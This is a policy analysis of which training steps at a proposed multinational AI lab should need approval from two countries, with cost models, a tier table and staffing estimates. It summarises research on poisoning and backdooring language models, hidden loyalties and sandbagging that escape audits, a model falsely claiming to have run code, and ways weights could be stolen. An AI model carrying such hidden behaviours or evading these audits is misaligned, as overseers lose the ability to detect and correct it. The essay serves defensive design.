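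Even so, rough guesses are often good enough. If a $100 review lowers an attempt's chance of success by 50 percentage points (m0 − m1 = 0.5), the signature on the $10 billion step pays for itself when more than one step in 50 million is an attempt. On the $100,000 step, it pays for itself only when more than one in 500 is. The true q could be hundreds of times higher or lower than the example's value without changing either decision.

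The lab can also rank steps without knowing q. If an insider is equally likely to attack either of two steps, q cancels out, and the step with the larger value of (m0 − m1)H/c comes first. For example, suppose the same people review two dataset edits, one for the main run and one for a throwaway experiment, equally well and at the same cost. The edit for the main run comes first whatever q is, because it could do more harm. An insider who wants to do real damage would also prefer the main run, which strengthens the ranking. When one step could do more harm but reviewers are worse at spotting trouble in it, the order depends on the actual numbers, which the member states will have to argue about.

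### How far one change can reach

The size of a change to training is a poor guide to how much it will affect the model. A team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger appeared. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

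The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A lab that required a second signature only for edits to more than 1% of the data would have let this edit through, because it was about 6,000 times smaller than the threshold. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

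The study covers only simple behaviours, such as gibberish or a switch from English to German. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights, so the number might not stay at 250. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive post-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the one backdoor they tried this on.

More complicated behaviour seems to take more data to train. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one particular politician, and to behave normally otherwise. The loyalty took about 60,000 conversations, whereas a simple backdoor in the same model took fewer than 1,000 examples. An insider who wants to train in subtle behaviour may therefore have to get a much larger change past the reviewers.

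The content of a dataset can also be misleading. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that when a model told to love cats produced lists of numbers, a second model trained on those lists could come to favour cats too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect in more cases than before, but also found it fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions the model received at the start of a conversation. In one test, a model that had picked up a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training, and in 13% when there were none.

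These were small open models, and Nief and colleagues couldn't examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the original study found the effect reliably. A lab that trains all of a model's weights may have little to fear from this effect, but it can't rule out related ones. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden preferences passed between different families of models and survived all 11 defences applied to the data, although the transfer's success depended on the share of poisoned data, not the number of examples.

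Training on one subject can also change behaviour on others. The best-known example is a model that learns to write insecure code and then gives harmful answers about unrelated matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, confirmed that such effects are broad but uneven, with some test questions bringing out much worse answers than others. None of the alternative training schedules they tried taught the narrow task as well while leaving the model clearly better behaved on other subjects. A reviewer who asks only what a dataset is about could therefore badly underestimate how widely it changes behaviour. However, a model that misbehaves on many subjects is easier to catch than one that misbehaves on one.

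### What audits find afterwards

If the lab could reliably find tampering in the finished model, it would need fewer signatures beforehand. *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, a 2025 policy brief by Miyazono, describes tampering at any stage as difficult to impossible to detect. Results from experiments in 2026 are more mixed.

The most encouraging study comes from Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and the auditor had two hours to identify the saboteurs. The auditor classified all five models correctly. The agent's own report identified only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of conversations obscured the evidence against the other two. None of the three had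 learned to hide what it was doing, so a real saboteur's model would probably be harder to catch.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is close to what a joint lab would fear. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its planted behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58% with the best additional tool. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22%, and no tool raised the agent's rate by more than about two percentage points.

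The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so today's stronger models might do better. People have sometimes done better too, as in an earlier blind test, mentioned by Sheshadri and colleagues, where three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. But the planted behaviours may have been easier to find than real ones, because the researchers added them to finished models with a short period of extra training.

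Narrow loyalties are even harder to detect. Lamerton and Roger's models favoured the chosen politician in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger the loyalty, but showed almost no favouritism toward other politicians or in other circumstances. Auditors using five standard questioning techniques found nothing unless they knew who the politician was, and even then their best result was 17%. The samples were small, at 30 answers per combination of model and technique, but the difference between 70% and zero is too large to attribute to chance.

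Auditors at a joint lab would have the advantage of knowing the most likely beneficiaries of a secret loyalty, the member governments. With nine members and, say, 100 situations in which the loyalty might appear, they would have 900 combinations to test. Lamerton and Roger used 20 conversations per combination, which would mean 18,000 conversations here, about nine times as many as in Anthropic's audit. AI agents could run that many, but the results would still be hard to interpret because some untampered models also gave answers that looked loyal when auditors pressed them.

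A newer method doesn't require that guess about the situation. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly trained models on examples of a suspected behaviour, changing only a small part of the weights in an add-on to each model, usually between 3% and 25%. Models that already had the behaviour picked it up faster than models that didn't. This distinguished five specially built models from harmless counterparts, which ten kinds of prompting had failed to do. The method also worked on an open model's tendency to claim it had run code when it hadn't, a flaw nobody had planted. The auditor still has to guess what kind of behaviour to look for, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

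Auditors may find deliberate underperformance especially hard to detect, and underperformance is the obvious choice for someone who wants a rival's project to fail. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in an earlier test, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify the underperforming ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the limits of that test, which had ten models and one audit team. The test doesn't provide a detection rate that a lab could put into the rule.

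For now, a joint lab probably shouldn't count on finding more than about half of well-hidden tampering after training, and it might find almost none of the narrowest kind. Inspecting the training data could help. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate 100 random conversations from each dataset for suspicious content. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. That would be enough to start an investigation, but the poison in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model was nearly 20,000 times more dilute than in the 3% dataset, and a random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly have contained none of it.

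### Retraining a model and recalling a theft

If the lab finds tampering before it releases the model, it can return to a clean checkpoint and retrain from there. This is more reliable than trying to remove the fault by training the tampered model further. Miyazono cites a 2024 experiment in which backdoors survived all the standard safety training.

A signature is therefore worth less when audits are more likely to find tampering in time. Suppose undetected tampering costs $10 billion, while tampering found before release costs $100 million in repeated training. If audits find 58% of cases in time, matching the best result in *AuditBench*, the average cost of tampering falls to about $4.3 billion, and the signature from the earlier example is worth about $21,000 instead of $50,000. If audits find 90%, it is worth about $5,500, so better audits could eventually make some signatures unnecessary.

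The members can't undo a theft of model weights. The lab can dismiss the thief and change every password, but it can't delete files from another government's computers or find out how many copies exist. Discovering the theft the next morning at least lets the members prepare. However good the audits are, the signature keeps its full value of $50,000, because audits only detect a theft after it happens and the signature has to prevent it.

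Encryption can limit the harm, since the files are useless to a thief without the key, but the lab must have encrypted them before the theft. Stolen weights also lose value as newer models overtake them, though a government that wants a model for hacking or weapons research could do a lot with it in the meantime.

Some tampering becomes nearly as permanent once people use the model. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a backdoored coding agent that its maker discovers nine months after release. The company can replace the agent, but banks and government agencies have to treat everything it wrote as suspect. A compromised model may also have produced training data for its successor. A lab can therefore undo tampering most easily before release, and a step shortly before release calls for more caution than the same step a year earlier.

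### What if the second reviewer misses it too?

A second signature adds little if the second reviewer can't see the flaw either, and this is a serious objection to requiring one for datasets. Draganov and colleagues' poisoned data got past multiple defences, including an AI model that had been told exactly how the attack worked and what it was for. A tired engineer with 40 minutes to read 5,000 harmless-looking examples would hardly do better.

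Suppose the signature lowers the chance of success by only one percentage point, so that m0 − m1 is 0.01 instead of 0.5. In the $10 billion case, the signature is still worth $1,000, ten times the cost of the review. But the smallest harm that justifies a $100 review rises from $20 million to $1 billion. The objection therefore removes the case for signatures on many moderately dangerous steps, but not on the most dangerous ones.

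Deterrence might restore some of the value. Suppose the reviewer lowers the chance of success only from 90% to 80%, but also deters half the attempts. The chance that a given step is a successful attack then falls from 0.9q to 0.4q, as low as in the original example. This works only if insiders believe the reviewer might catch them, and a saboteur who has read the research on hidden poisoning may not believe it.

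The objection is much weaker for stolen weights. Before approving a copy of the weights, a reviewer has to know who asked for it, where it is going and whether the member governments agreed to it. A competent person can check all of that without having to find a subtle flaw, so m0 − m1 can be large.

For data, the lab could ask the second reviewer to check whether a dataset can be reproduced, which is easier than judging whether its examples look harmless. Besides the log of changes to the data, Banerjee and Aarne want a record of which model generated each piece of synthetic data. A reviewer from another country could use those records to run the same program on the same inputs and compare the results. If the two datasets differ where they should match, someone may have altered one of them. The comparison wouldn't help if the model that generated the data was compromised, so the reviewer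 would also have to trace that model's history.

The lab can also measure how much its reviewers catch, though it can't measure q or H. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad examples to check that data filters still work. A joint lab could test its reviewers the same way, with harmless imitations of sabotage. If the second reviewer for some kind of change turned out to catch almost nothing, the lab could stop requiring that signature and use the reviewers' time elsewhere.

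## Which training steps belong in which tier?

Most training steps don't need a second country's approval. The exceptions are steps that can change the final model, take it out of the lab, or switch off the checks on everything else. The table lists a proposed tier for each step, based on the four tests. No lab publishes how often its staff take most of these steps, so the frequencies are guesses.

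| Step | What it can affect | Would tampering come to light? | Can the lab undo it? | How often | Proposed tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | Usually nothing else | Often not, but it rarely matters | Yes | Thousands a day | Logged |
| Raw data edits | Nothing until a main run uses the data | Sometimes | Yes, by restoring the old version | Hundreds a day | Peer-reviewed |
| Final data mixture | The whole model | Often not | Only by retraining | A few times per run | Dual-control |
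| Training code in the main run | The whole model | Crude changes would, subtle ones might not | Yes, but it loses computing time | Weekly | Dual-control |
| Reward models and the data behind them | The model's behaviour, perhaps its goals | Often not | By repeating post-training | Several times per model | Dual-control |
| Automated graders | The same, if their marks feed into training | Sometimes, if staff mark old answers again | By repeating post-training | Weekly | Dual-control for the final model, otherwise peer-reviewed |
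| Checkpoint promotion | Everything trained from that checkpoint | A swapped file would, if the lab recorded the original | Yes, before release | Weekly | Dual-control |
| Evaluation pass marks | Whether a bad model gets out | Yes, from the log | Only before release | A few times per model | Dual-control |
| Logging and access settings | Every other check | Not if someone turned off the log | The setting yes, what happened meanwhile no | Weekly | Dual-control |
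| Written statement of intended behaviour | The model's behaviour everywhere | Yes, because every member can read it | By repeating post-training | A few times a year | Board-level |
| Weight export | Who has the model | Perhaps, but too late | No | A few times a month | Dual-control, or board-level for a new destination |

Automated graders are programs that score a model's answers, for example by running code the model has written. When the scores are used in training, a grader does the same job as a reward model and needs the same protection.

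The tier depends on where a change will take effect. Deleting 1,000 web pages from a copy of a dataset needs only a log entry if the copy is used just for a throwaway experiment. The same deletion needs peer review if the dataset is shared, and it becomes part of a dual-control decision when the lab chooses the data for the main run.

### What labs already reserve for two people

Requiring two people to approve access to weights is an established idea. RAND (2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five levels of security for AI companies. At the third level, which covers threats from insiders as well as outside hackers, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy of the full weights. At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and no "force submit" feature may let anyone bypass that approval.

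RAND would also let only 20 people copy the weights. In a lab with nine member countries, that is about two people per country, so one illness could delay a copy if the rule required a particular country's approval. Some of the experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

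In May 2025 Anthropic described a similar rule. An employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorisation at the time. Access then expires automatically. Some changes to code that protects the weights need additional reviews, and Claude helps with the routine ones. But these protections were not designed to stop employees working for a foreign state, which is the threat a joint lab would worry about most.

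*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for RAND's fifth and highest security level. It calls for dual authorisation especially for work with the most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. It also separates experiments from the weights. Only tested and signed code may run on the computers that hold the weights, and nobody may program there interactively. Elsewhere on the network, experiments, including those written by AI models, can run in confined environments without full human review. This division resembles the one between the logged and dual-control tiers.

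Training data gets less protection in these documents than weights and code. RAND's report covers theft but not tampering. Thiergart and colleagues would keep all outside data separate until automated screening clears it, with people checking what the software flags. However, they consider reliable detection of poisoned data an unsolved problem. Banerjee and Aarne go furthest, calling for several parties to authorise dataset changes.

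Bank regulators have learned to keep the top tier small. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014), banks sort changes to their credit risk models into those that need their supervisor's approval, those that need two months' notice, and those that need only a notification afterwards. The European Banking Authority's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) reports that too many changes needed approval, which delayed improvements to the models and left supervisors less time to investigate problems on their own initiative.

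The draft would still require approval for fundamental changes, such as a complete redesign. Most other changes would need approval only if their effect on the bank's figures passed a threshold. A joint lab should copy the short list of changes that always need approval, but not the threshold, since a tiny change to training data can have a large effect.

### The final data mixture

The final data mixture determines which datasets the model trains on and how often. An insider could do harm by changing only the proportions. If a dataset contains 100 poisoned documents, tripling its share could make the model train on each of them three times. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor, but 250 were enough. Repeated documents may be less effective than new ones, but no one should be able to change the mixture alone.

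The data mixture is also a convenient point to require a signature, because it combines thousands of earlier edits into one list that changes only a few times per run. The lab plans the run weeks ahead, so foreign reviewers can follow the work as it develops instead of starting their review when the chips are ready.

A sceptic would say that nobody can review such a list properly. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens (fragments of words). One person reading 300 tokens a minute, six hours a day, would need about 2.5 million years to read them all. They also calculate that even if a software filter caught 99.9% of poisoned data, an attacker could get a backdoor through by poisoning 0.00029% of the data.

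The sceptic is right that the second reviewer can't certify the text, but the reviewer would check where each dataset came from, which approved programs processed it, and whether its share matches the mixture tested in the small experiments. If a collection of court records has tripled in size since the last test, somebody has to explain why. These checks make it harder to slip in a dataset at the last moment, but they do little against poisoned data that was already on the public web, or that an insider added months earlier under a plausible description.

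This is less protection than "approved by two countries" suggests, but the possible harm is so great that even a small chance of stopping an attempt can justify several days of review.

### Reward models

A lab typically builds a reward model by asking people to compare pairs of answers and training the model to predict which one they will prefer. The main model then learns from many of the reward model's scores, so a small bias in the comparisons can influence it repeatedly. For example, an insider could alter the comparisons about trade disputes so that answers favouring one government score slightly higher. The main model isn't trained directly on the altered comparisons, so a search of its training text would not find them.

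Reward models need frequent repairs. For example, a model in training may start padding all its answers because long answers score well, and researchers then want to correct the reward model within hours. If two countries had to approve every correction, a team might spend more time waiting than experimenting, and it might leave known faults in place rather than ask for approval.

The lab can avoid most of this by requiring signatures only for the run that produces the final model. Researchers could still change reward models freely in experimental runs. Before the final run, staff from two countries would approve the reward model and the comparisons behind it. If the team wanted to release a model from an experimental run, it would have to repeat the run with approved versions or have both countries review every version used in that run.

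Some delay would remain. If a fault appears on a Friday night halfway through the final run, the run has to pause unless a foreign reviewer is on duty. The lab could shorten such pauses by keeping reviewers on call, but it shouldn't let the team change the reward model first and ask for approval on Monday, because the main model would have spent the weekend learning from the new scores.

Besides reading comparisons, a second reviewer can test the reward model for bias by having it score 1,000 pairs of answers that are identical except for the country they mention. If the difference in score varies by about one point from pair to pair, the average difference over 1,000 pairs is accurate to about 0.03 points, so a consistent bias of 0.1 points would stand out. A saboteur could still hide a bias that appears only in circumstances the test doesn't cover, so the reviewer should choose the test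 questions and keep them secret from the reward model's developers.

### Weight export

The case for requiring two signatures is simplest for weight export, because exports are rare, irreversible and easy to review. The request should state the checkpoint, its destination, how many copies the recipient needs, and who will hold the keys.

A signature requirement won't prevent theft if an administrator can copy the files directly, so the lab needs technical barriers that leave no practical way to take the weights without both approvals. For example, it could split the decryption key between the two countries' staff and physically limit how much data can leave the cluster.

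Limiting outgoing data slows the theft of model weights, which gives more time to catch the thieves, but does not make theft impossible. In one of RAND's examples, up to 50 researcher accounts can run their own code on the weights, and each can take out only one gigabyte of results a month. If ten of the 50 researchers worked for the same government, they would need 100 months to remove a one-terabyte model. RAND warns, however, that a model can still work well when its weights are stored at lower precision. If that cut the file to a quarter of its size, the ten could finish in 25 months.

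RAND's experts argued about both the drawbacks and the benefits of limits on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues would require staff to use encrypted physical media to move any data above the limit, and they admit this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. In 2025, Anthropic called its own limits preliminary.

RAND allows one approval to cover a fixed number of copies, so routine copying doesn't need constant requests. For example, two signatures could authorise 40 copies for a named data centre that serves users. The board should decide whether to send weights to a new destination, because that changes which government has physical control of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping weights at a small number of sites whose security another party can verify. That would help here too, because requiring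 signatures doesn't prevent a host government from seizing the weights by force.

### Where the table is open to dispute

Changes to training code seem to belong in the dual-control tier, though the case is close. The code determines which files the cluster loads, so someone who can change it alone could replace the approved dataset with another one. The arguments for ordinary peer review are that a bad change often crashes the run or sharply increases the model's errors, and that engineers may need to repair a fault while thousands of chips stand idle. Restarts don't seem to need dual control. An engineer should be able to restart the run at any hour with approved code and the latest genuine checkpoint, and only have to log it.

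The argument for early foreign checks on raw data edits is that reviewers of the final mixture can't reopen every edit, so an earlier check might catch something they would miss. But these edits are numerous, and the lab can reverse them until the main run starts. A compromise is to notify other member states of each edit and let them ask for a closer look, much as bank supervisors can object to a change during a notice period. Letting edits proceed if nobody objects is acceptable only because two countries must approve the mixture later.

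Evaluation pass marks could reasonably go in a higher or lower tier. They may not seem to need foreign approval because they don't change the model, but lowering the pass mark on a test for dangerous hacking skills is partly a political decision about how much risk to accept. The board could set the limits that member governments care about most, while staff from two countries approve the tests and scores used to apply them. Changing a test's questions can matter as much as changing its pass mark, so both belong in the same tier.

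Automated graders are contested mainly because there may be many of them. A lab might train a model on thousands of kinds of tasks, each with its own grader. Two countries could approve a common template once and then examine only the graders that depart from it, but an insider would look for a way to hide something within the template.

### Board votes and staff signatures

The draft treaty in MacAskill's proposal for Forethought names nine kinds of major decision:

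- which company gets the contract to develop the AI
- what limits to place on the written statement of how the model should behave
- when to deploy a model
- when to release its weights
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
- whether to exclude a country or company that wants to join
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- how to enforce the project's agreements
- whether to amend the treaty

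The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for these decisions, but it leaves out the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, which MacAskill's main text also requires. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. If nobody else had bought in yet and votes were proportional to the equity already held, the United States would have 78% of the votes, enough to pass a major decision alone unless the other founders' consent was also required.

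A board vote settles what the member governments want. Under full dual control, staff who can examine a particular file or action decide whether it should go ahead. For example, MacAskill wants the limits on the model's intended behaviour to rule out loyalty to any one country or person. Governments should vote on that, since two engineers have no mandate to decide it for them. But after the vote, a single engineer could still train a reward model that favours one country.

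MacAskill's list doesn't cover that engineer's work. It leaves out data mixtures, reward models, training code, checkpoints and access settings, all of which a contractor's staff would presumably handle. The plan to encrypt the weights and split them among the founders would help against theft, but not against someone who corrupts the model before the founders encrypt it. A later vote on deployment would help only if tests had already found the corruption.

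Hastings-Woodhouse's board would vote more often and would also limit how much authority AI systems have in the project's research. Those limits are a good addition to the board-level tier, because letting AI agents approve each other's changes would affect every other rule. The technical staff's daily work would still need a separate check between votes.

The board can't provide that check by voting more often, because its members would depend on summaries and nine governments couldn't study a new reward model every few days. Staff signatures can't replace the board either. An American and a British engineer might both find a weight export technically sound even though seven other governments would object to its destination.

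### Changes that move between tiers

An experiment begins in the logged tier because it affects nothing else. If it works and researchers want to add its code or data to the main run, everything they add should have to meet the dual-control standard, not just the last edit. The reviewers would compare the complete files with what the main run already uses, so they wouldn't have to read 300 abandoned versions.

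Sometimes the lab adopts an experiment's conclusion without copying any of its files. A researcher might fake results to persuade colleagues that a weaker training method works better. The colleagues would then write honest code for a bad method, and both reviewers would approve it without detecting the fraud. A few results determine how the main run works, and someone from another country should repeat those experiments before the lab relies on them.

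An insider could also split one harmful change into many small ones. Fifty edits of ten documents each would look trivial individually but add 500 documents to the data. EU banking rules forbid banks from splitting one important model change into several lesser ones. A joint lab can't rely on people to obey such a rule, but its software can compare each new version with the last one that two countries approved. After the fiftieth edit, the reviewers would see all 500 documents together. The comparison should include everyone's edits, since an insider may have help or use someone else's account.

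Misclassification needs a similar safeguard. The software should set each change's tier based on where the change will take effect, and the change's author should be able to raise the tier but never lower it. Other member states should be able to raise it too. A state could slow the whole lab without refusing anything by repeatedly moving routine changes to a higher tier, so the board should see how often each state uses this power.

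Data generated by an AI model, such as ten million practice questions, may look harmless even if that model was compromised. Banerjee and Aarne recommend particular care with data from the model being trained, because hidden traits pass most easily between models that share an origin.

The two countries should therefore approve the data along with the model that generated it, the instructions that model received, and the program that selected its answers. If the lab lacks records for any of these, it should use the data only in experiments and keep it out of the main run. This would exclude some useful material, especially from commercial suppliers that won't reveal how they made it. Reviewers could ask the lab to regenerate a sample, though a model may answer the same question differently each time unless the lab has saved the random numbers it used.

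A change to the tier rules can do more damage than any single change made under them. For example, moving reward models into the peer-reviewed tier would mean that no future version needed a foreign signature. Lowering a step's tier should therefore require a board vote, but staff from two countries should be able to raise it immediately after an incident. The software that assigns tiers must have the same protection. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls, so a joint lab's director should be able to stop a run in an emergency but not suspend the signature requirement.

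### Signing at promotion

Approval does little good if someone can alter the file afterwards, so both countries should sign a list of hashes, or digital fingerprints, when the lab promotes something to the main run. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

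For a main run, the list would cover the datasets, the filters, the training code, the settings and the starting checkpoint. For post-training, it would also cover the reward models and graders. A reviewer from each country examines the files, calculates their fingerprints, and signs the list with a cryptographic key that the other country can't use. Before the cluster loads a file, it calculates the fingerprint again and compares it with the signed list. If somebody has changed even one document since the approval, the fingerprints don't match and the cluster doesn't start. The author then has to submit a new list, and the reviewers see what has changed.

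This method lets researchers edit freely until promotion, when a single decision covers all their edits. It also deals with splitting, because the signed list is the fixed version used for the next comparison. If the list is long, reviewers can take one fingerprint of the whole list and sign that.

Signing is well established for ordinary software, and security specialists are adapting it to AI. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced guidance from a group of companies, governments and academics on signing models and related files. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends signing both weights and training data so users can verify which checkpoint they are running. A joint lab would mainly have to add the second country's signature and make the cluster require it.

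Signing works less well during training. The weights change with every update, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with, as Banerjee and Aarne note. The lab can sign the files that go in and the checkpoints that come out, but an attacker might interfere in between. Saving every version would leave a record, but a one-terabyte model saved after each of 100,000 updates would fill 100,000 terabytes. Another option is to repeat a randomly chosen stretch of training and see whether it leads to the same checkpoint. This would work reliably only if engineers made training exactly repeatable, which it normally isn't.

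Also, a matching fingerprint shows only that a file is the one both countries approved, not that it is harmless. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that records fingerprints of the data and models used in training, and acknowledges that the system would not detect a poisoned but correctly formatted dataset. If both reviewers miss a backdoor, their signatures protect it from alteration along with the rest of the file.

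The reviewers must also be sure that they are signing the files they examined. If one country's staff control the program that displays the files and calculates their fingerprints, they could show a clean dataset and submit the fingerprint of a poisoned one. Each country should therefore calculate the fingerprints with its own software on its own computers. If the finished model turns out to be corrupt, investigators will at least know which files went into it and who approved them.

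## How much speed does tiering win back, and does the remaining delay matter?

When every change needed approval, the imaginary lab with 1,000 staff and 5,000 changes a day needed about 139 foreign reviewers. Suppose it now puts 80% of its changes in the logged tier, 19% in the peer-reviewed tier and 1% in the dual-control tier. Board decisions are too rare to affect the total. Staff from another member state check a sample of the logged and peer-reviewed changes afterwards, and every dual-control change in advance. The shares and review times are assumptions.

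| Tier | Changes a day | What another state checks | Time per check | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | 4,000 | 5%, afterwards | 10 minutes | 33 |
| Peer-reviewed | 950 | 10%, afterwards | 10 minutes | 16 |
| Dual-control | 50 | All, in advance | 2 hours | 100 |

Tiering cuts total review time from 833 hours a day to about 149. If each reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the lab needs 25 reviewers, or 31 to keep them only 80% busy. Even if each sample check took 40 minutes, about 50 reviewers would be enough, compared with 556 under the universal rule.

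The 1% for dual control is probably too high. It comes to 12,500 changes a year, while most of the steps that belong in that tier happen weekly or a few times per model. With ten such changes a week, the lab would need only nine reviewers. But two hours is far too short for a final data mixture, which could take a team days to review. The two-hour average is realistic only if most of the 50 changes are small, such as a one-line fix to the training code.

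Reviewers would also have more time for each change. Under the universal rule each reviewer handled 36 changes a day, but with tiering 17 reviewers could handle all the dual-control changes at about three a day each.

### One per cent on average

Under tiering, only dual-control changes wait for another country's approval. With 24-hour cycles and 24-hour waits, the average cycle is only about a quarter of an hour longer, so the throughput formula gives an average loss of about 1% instead of the 50% lost when every change waits. An AI agent with a one-hour cycle loses 4% of its throughput instead of 80% if approval takes four hours, and 19% instead of 96% if it takes 24.

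For agents, ordinary peer review would now be the bigger obstacle. If 19% of an agent's steps wait four hours for a colleague of any nationality, its throughput falls by 43%. A company in a single country has the same problem if it requires human review, so the slowdown doesn't come from working across borders.

Some companies no longer require a person to review every change, though. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) contrasts the software organisations OWASP and Debian, whose guidelines do require this, with companies such as OpenAI and StrongDM, which have built systems where agents develop software almost without people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that told its staff to double their output with AI. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose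 from about 19% to 84%. A joint lab that kept human peer review could lose ground to such companies even if it dropped every cross-national rule.

### Twenty days on the critical path

The 1% average is misleading because dual-control steps cluster at points that the rest of the work depends on, such as the choice of data and the launch of the main run. Suppose a model takes 180 days from the first plan to the finished weights, and 20 one-day approvals are added to the critical path. The model then takes 200 days, 11% longer, even though 99% of the lab's changes did not have to wait for approval from abroad.

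At 50 a day, the lab would handle more than 6,000 dual-control requests in those six months, but only 20 of them would affect the finishing date. Managers should therefore track how many days approvals add to that date and ignore the average wait. Cutting the 20 waits to four hours each would reduce the delay to a little over three days. A single two-week dispute between governments would add 8% to the six-month schedule.

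### Shifts and deadlines

Posting reviewers from all member states to one site shortens waits during office hours, but it gives the host government, which issues the reviewers' visas, some power over the other members.

Nights and weekends are expensive to cover. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. To keep reviewers from two states always on duty in each of eight specialities, the lab would need 80 people to fill 16 posts, although the workload justifies only 25. It could avoid most of the extra staffing by covering nights and weekends only in the specialities needed at the time, which would exclude judging reward models during pre-training.

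Response deadlines, with late requests passing to another eligible reviewer, are cheaper. But a reviewer can meet a deadline by reading less.

Some evidence suggests that busy reviewers read less. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The code changes they reviewed hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The reviewers may have learned which agents to trust, but reviews also took about 3.5 times as long to arrive, which suggests overload.

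*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30% of the changes from "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. A joint lab with a deadline should therefore also measure how many planted faults its reviewers catch, and relax the deadline if that number drops.

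### Approving a range in advance

As with a bank's standard changes, two countries can approve a range of settings once and let staff make changes within it. For example, they might let engineers choose any learning rate between two limits during the main run, and keep the change if the model's error on a fixed test has risen by no more than 1% six hours later. Software would check the setting, run the test and restore the earlier checkpoint if the model failed. Engineers could then adjust the run at night without waking anyone for approval.

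The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does something similar for medical devices that contain AI, because manufacturers want to keep retraining them. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety normally requires a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued in August 2025) lets a manufacturer's application include a plan for future changes. The plan describes each change, explains how the manufacturer will make and test it, defines what counts as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks.

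Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. If a retrained model misses its pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Changing the plan generally requires a new application.

Fibresolve, for instance, is a program that reads chest scans to help diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 along with a change plan. Its developers later added the patient's age, sex and lung capacity to its inputs. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The plan allowed the new version to be at most ten percentage points worse. The new version detected 44.6% of the patients with the disease, against 41.0% for the old one, and correctly ruled out 88.0% of the others, against 86.6%. Those gains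 are too small to prove that the new version is better, but the test ruled out a ten-point decline.

Each version was compared with the one that the FDA originally authorised. If each version only had to come within ten points of the one before it, five updates could add up to a 50-point drop without breaking the rule. Comparing each change with the last version that two countries approved would prevent the same drift in a joint lab.

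Such a test still wouldn't detect a backdoor. Ranges therefore work well for numerical settings whose effects show up quickly, but poorly for training data and reward models. Settings that are harmless separately can also be harmful together, so the two countries would have to approve combinations. The FDA recommends that plans contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. If ranges like these covered 30 of the 50 daily dual-control changes, the lab would need 15 reviewers instead of 25.

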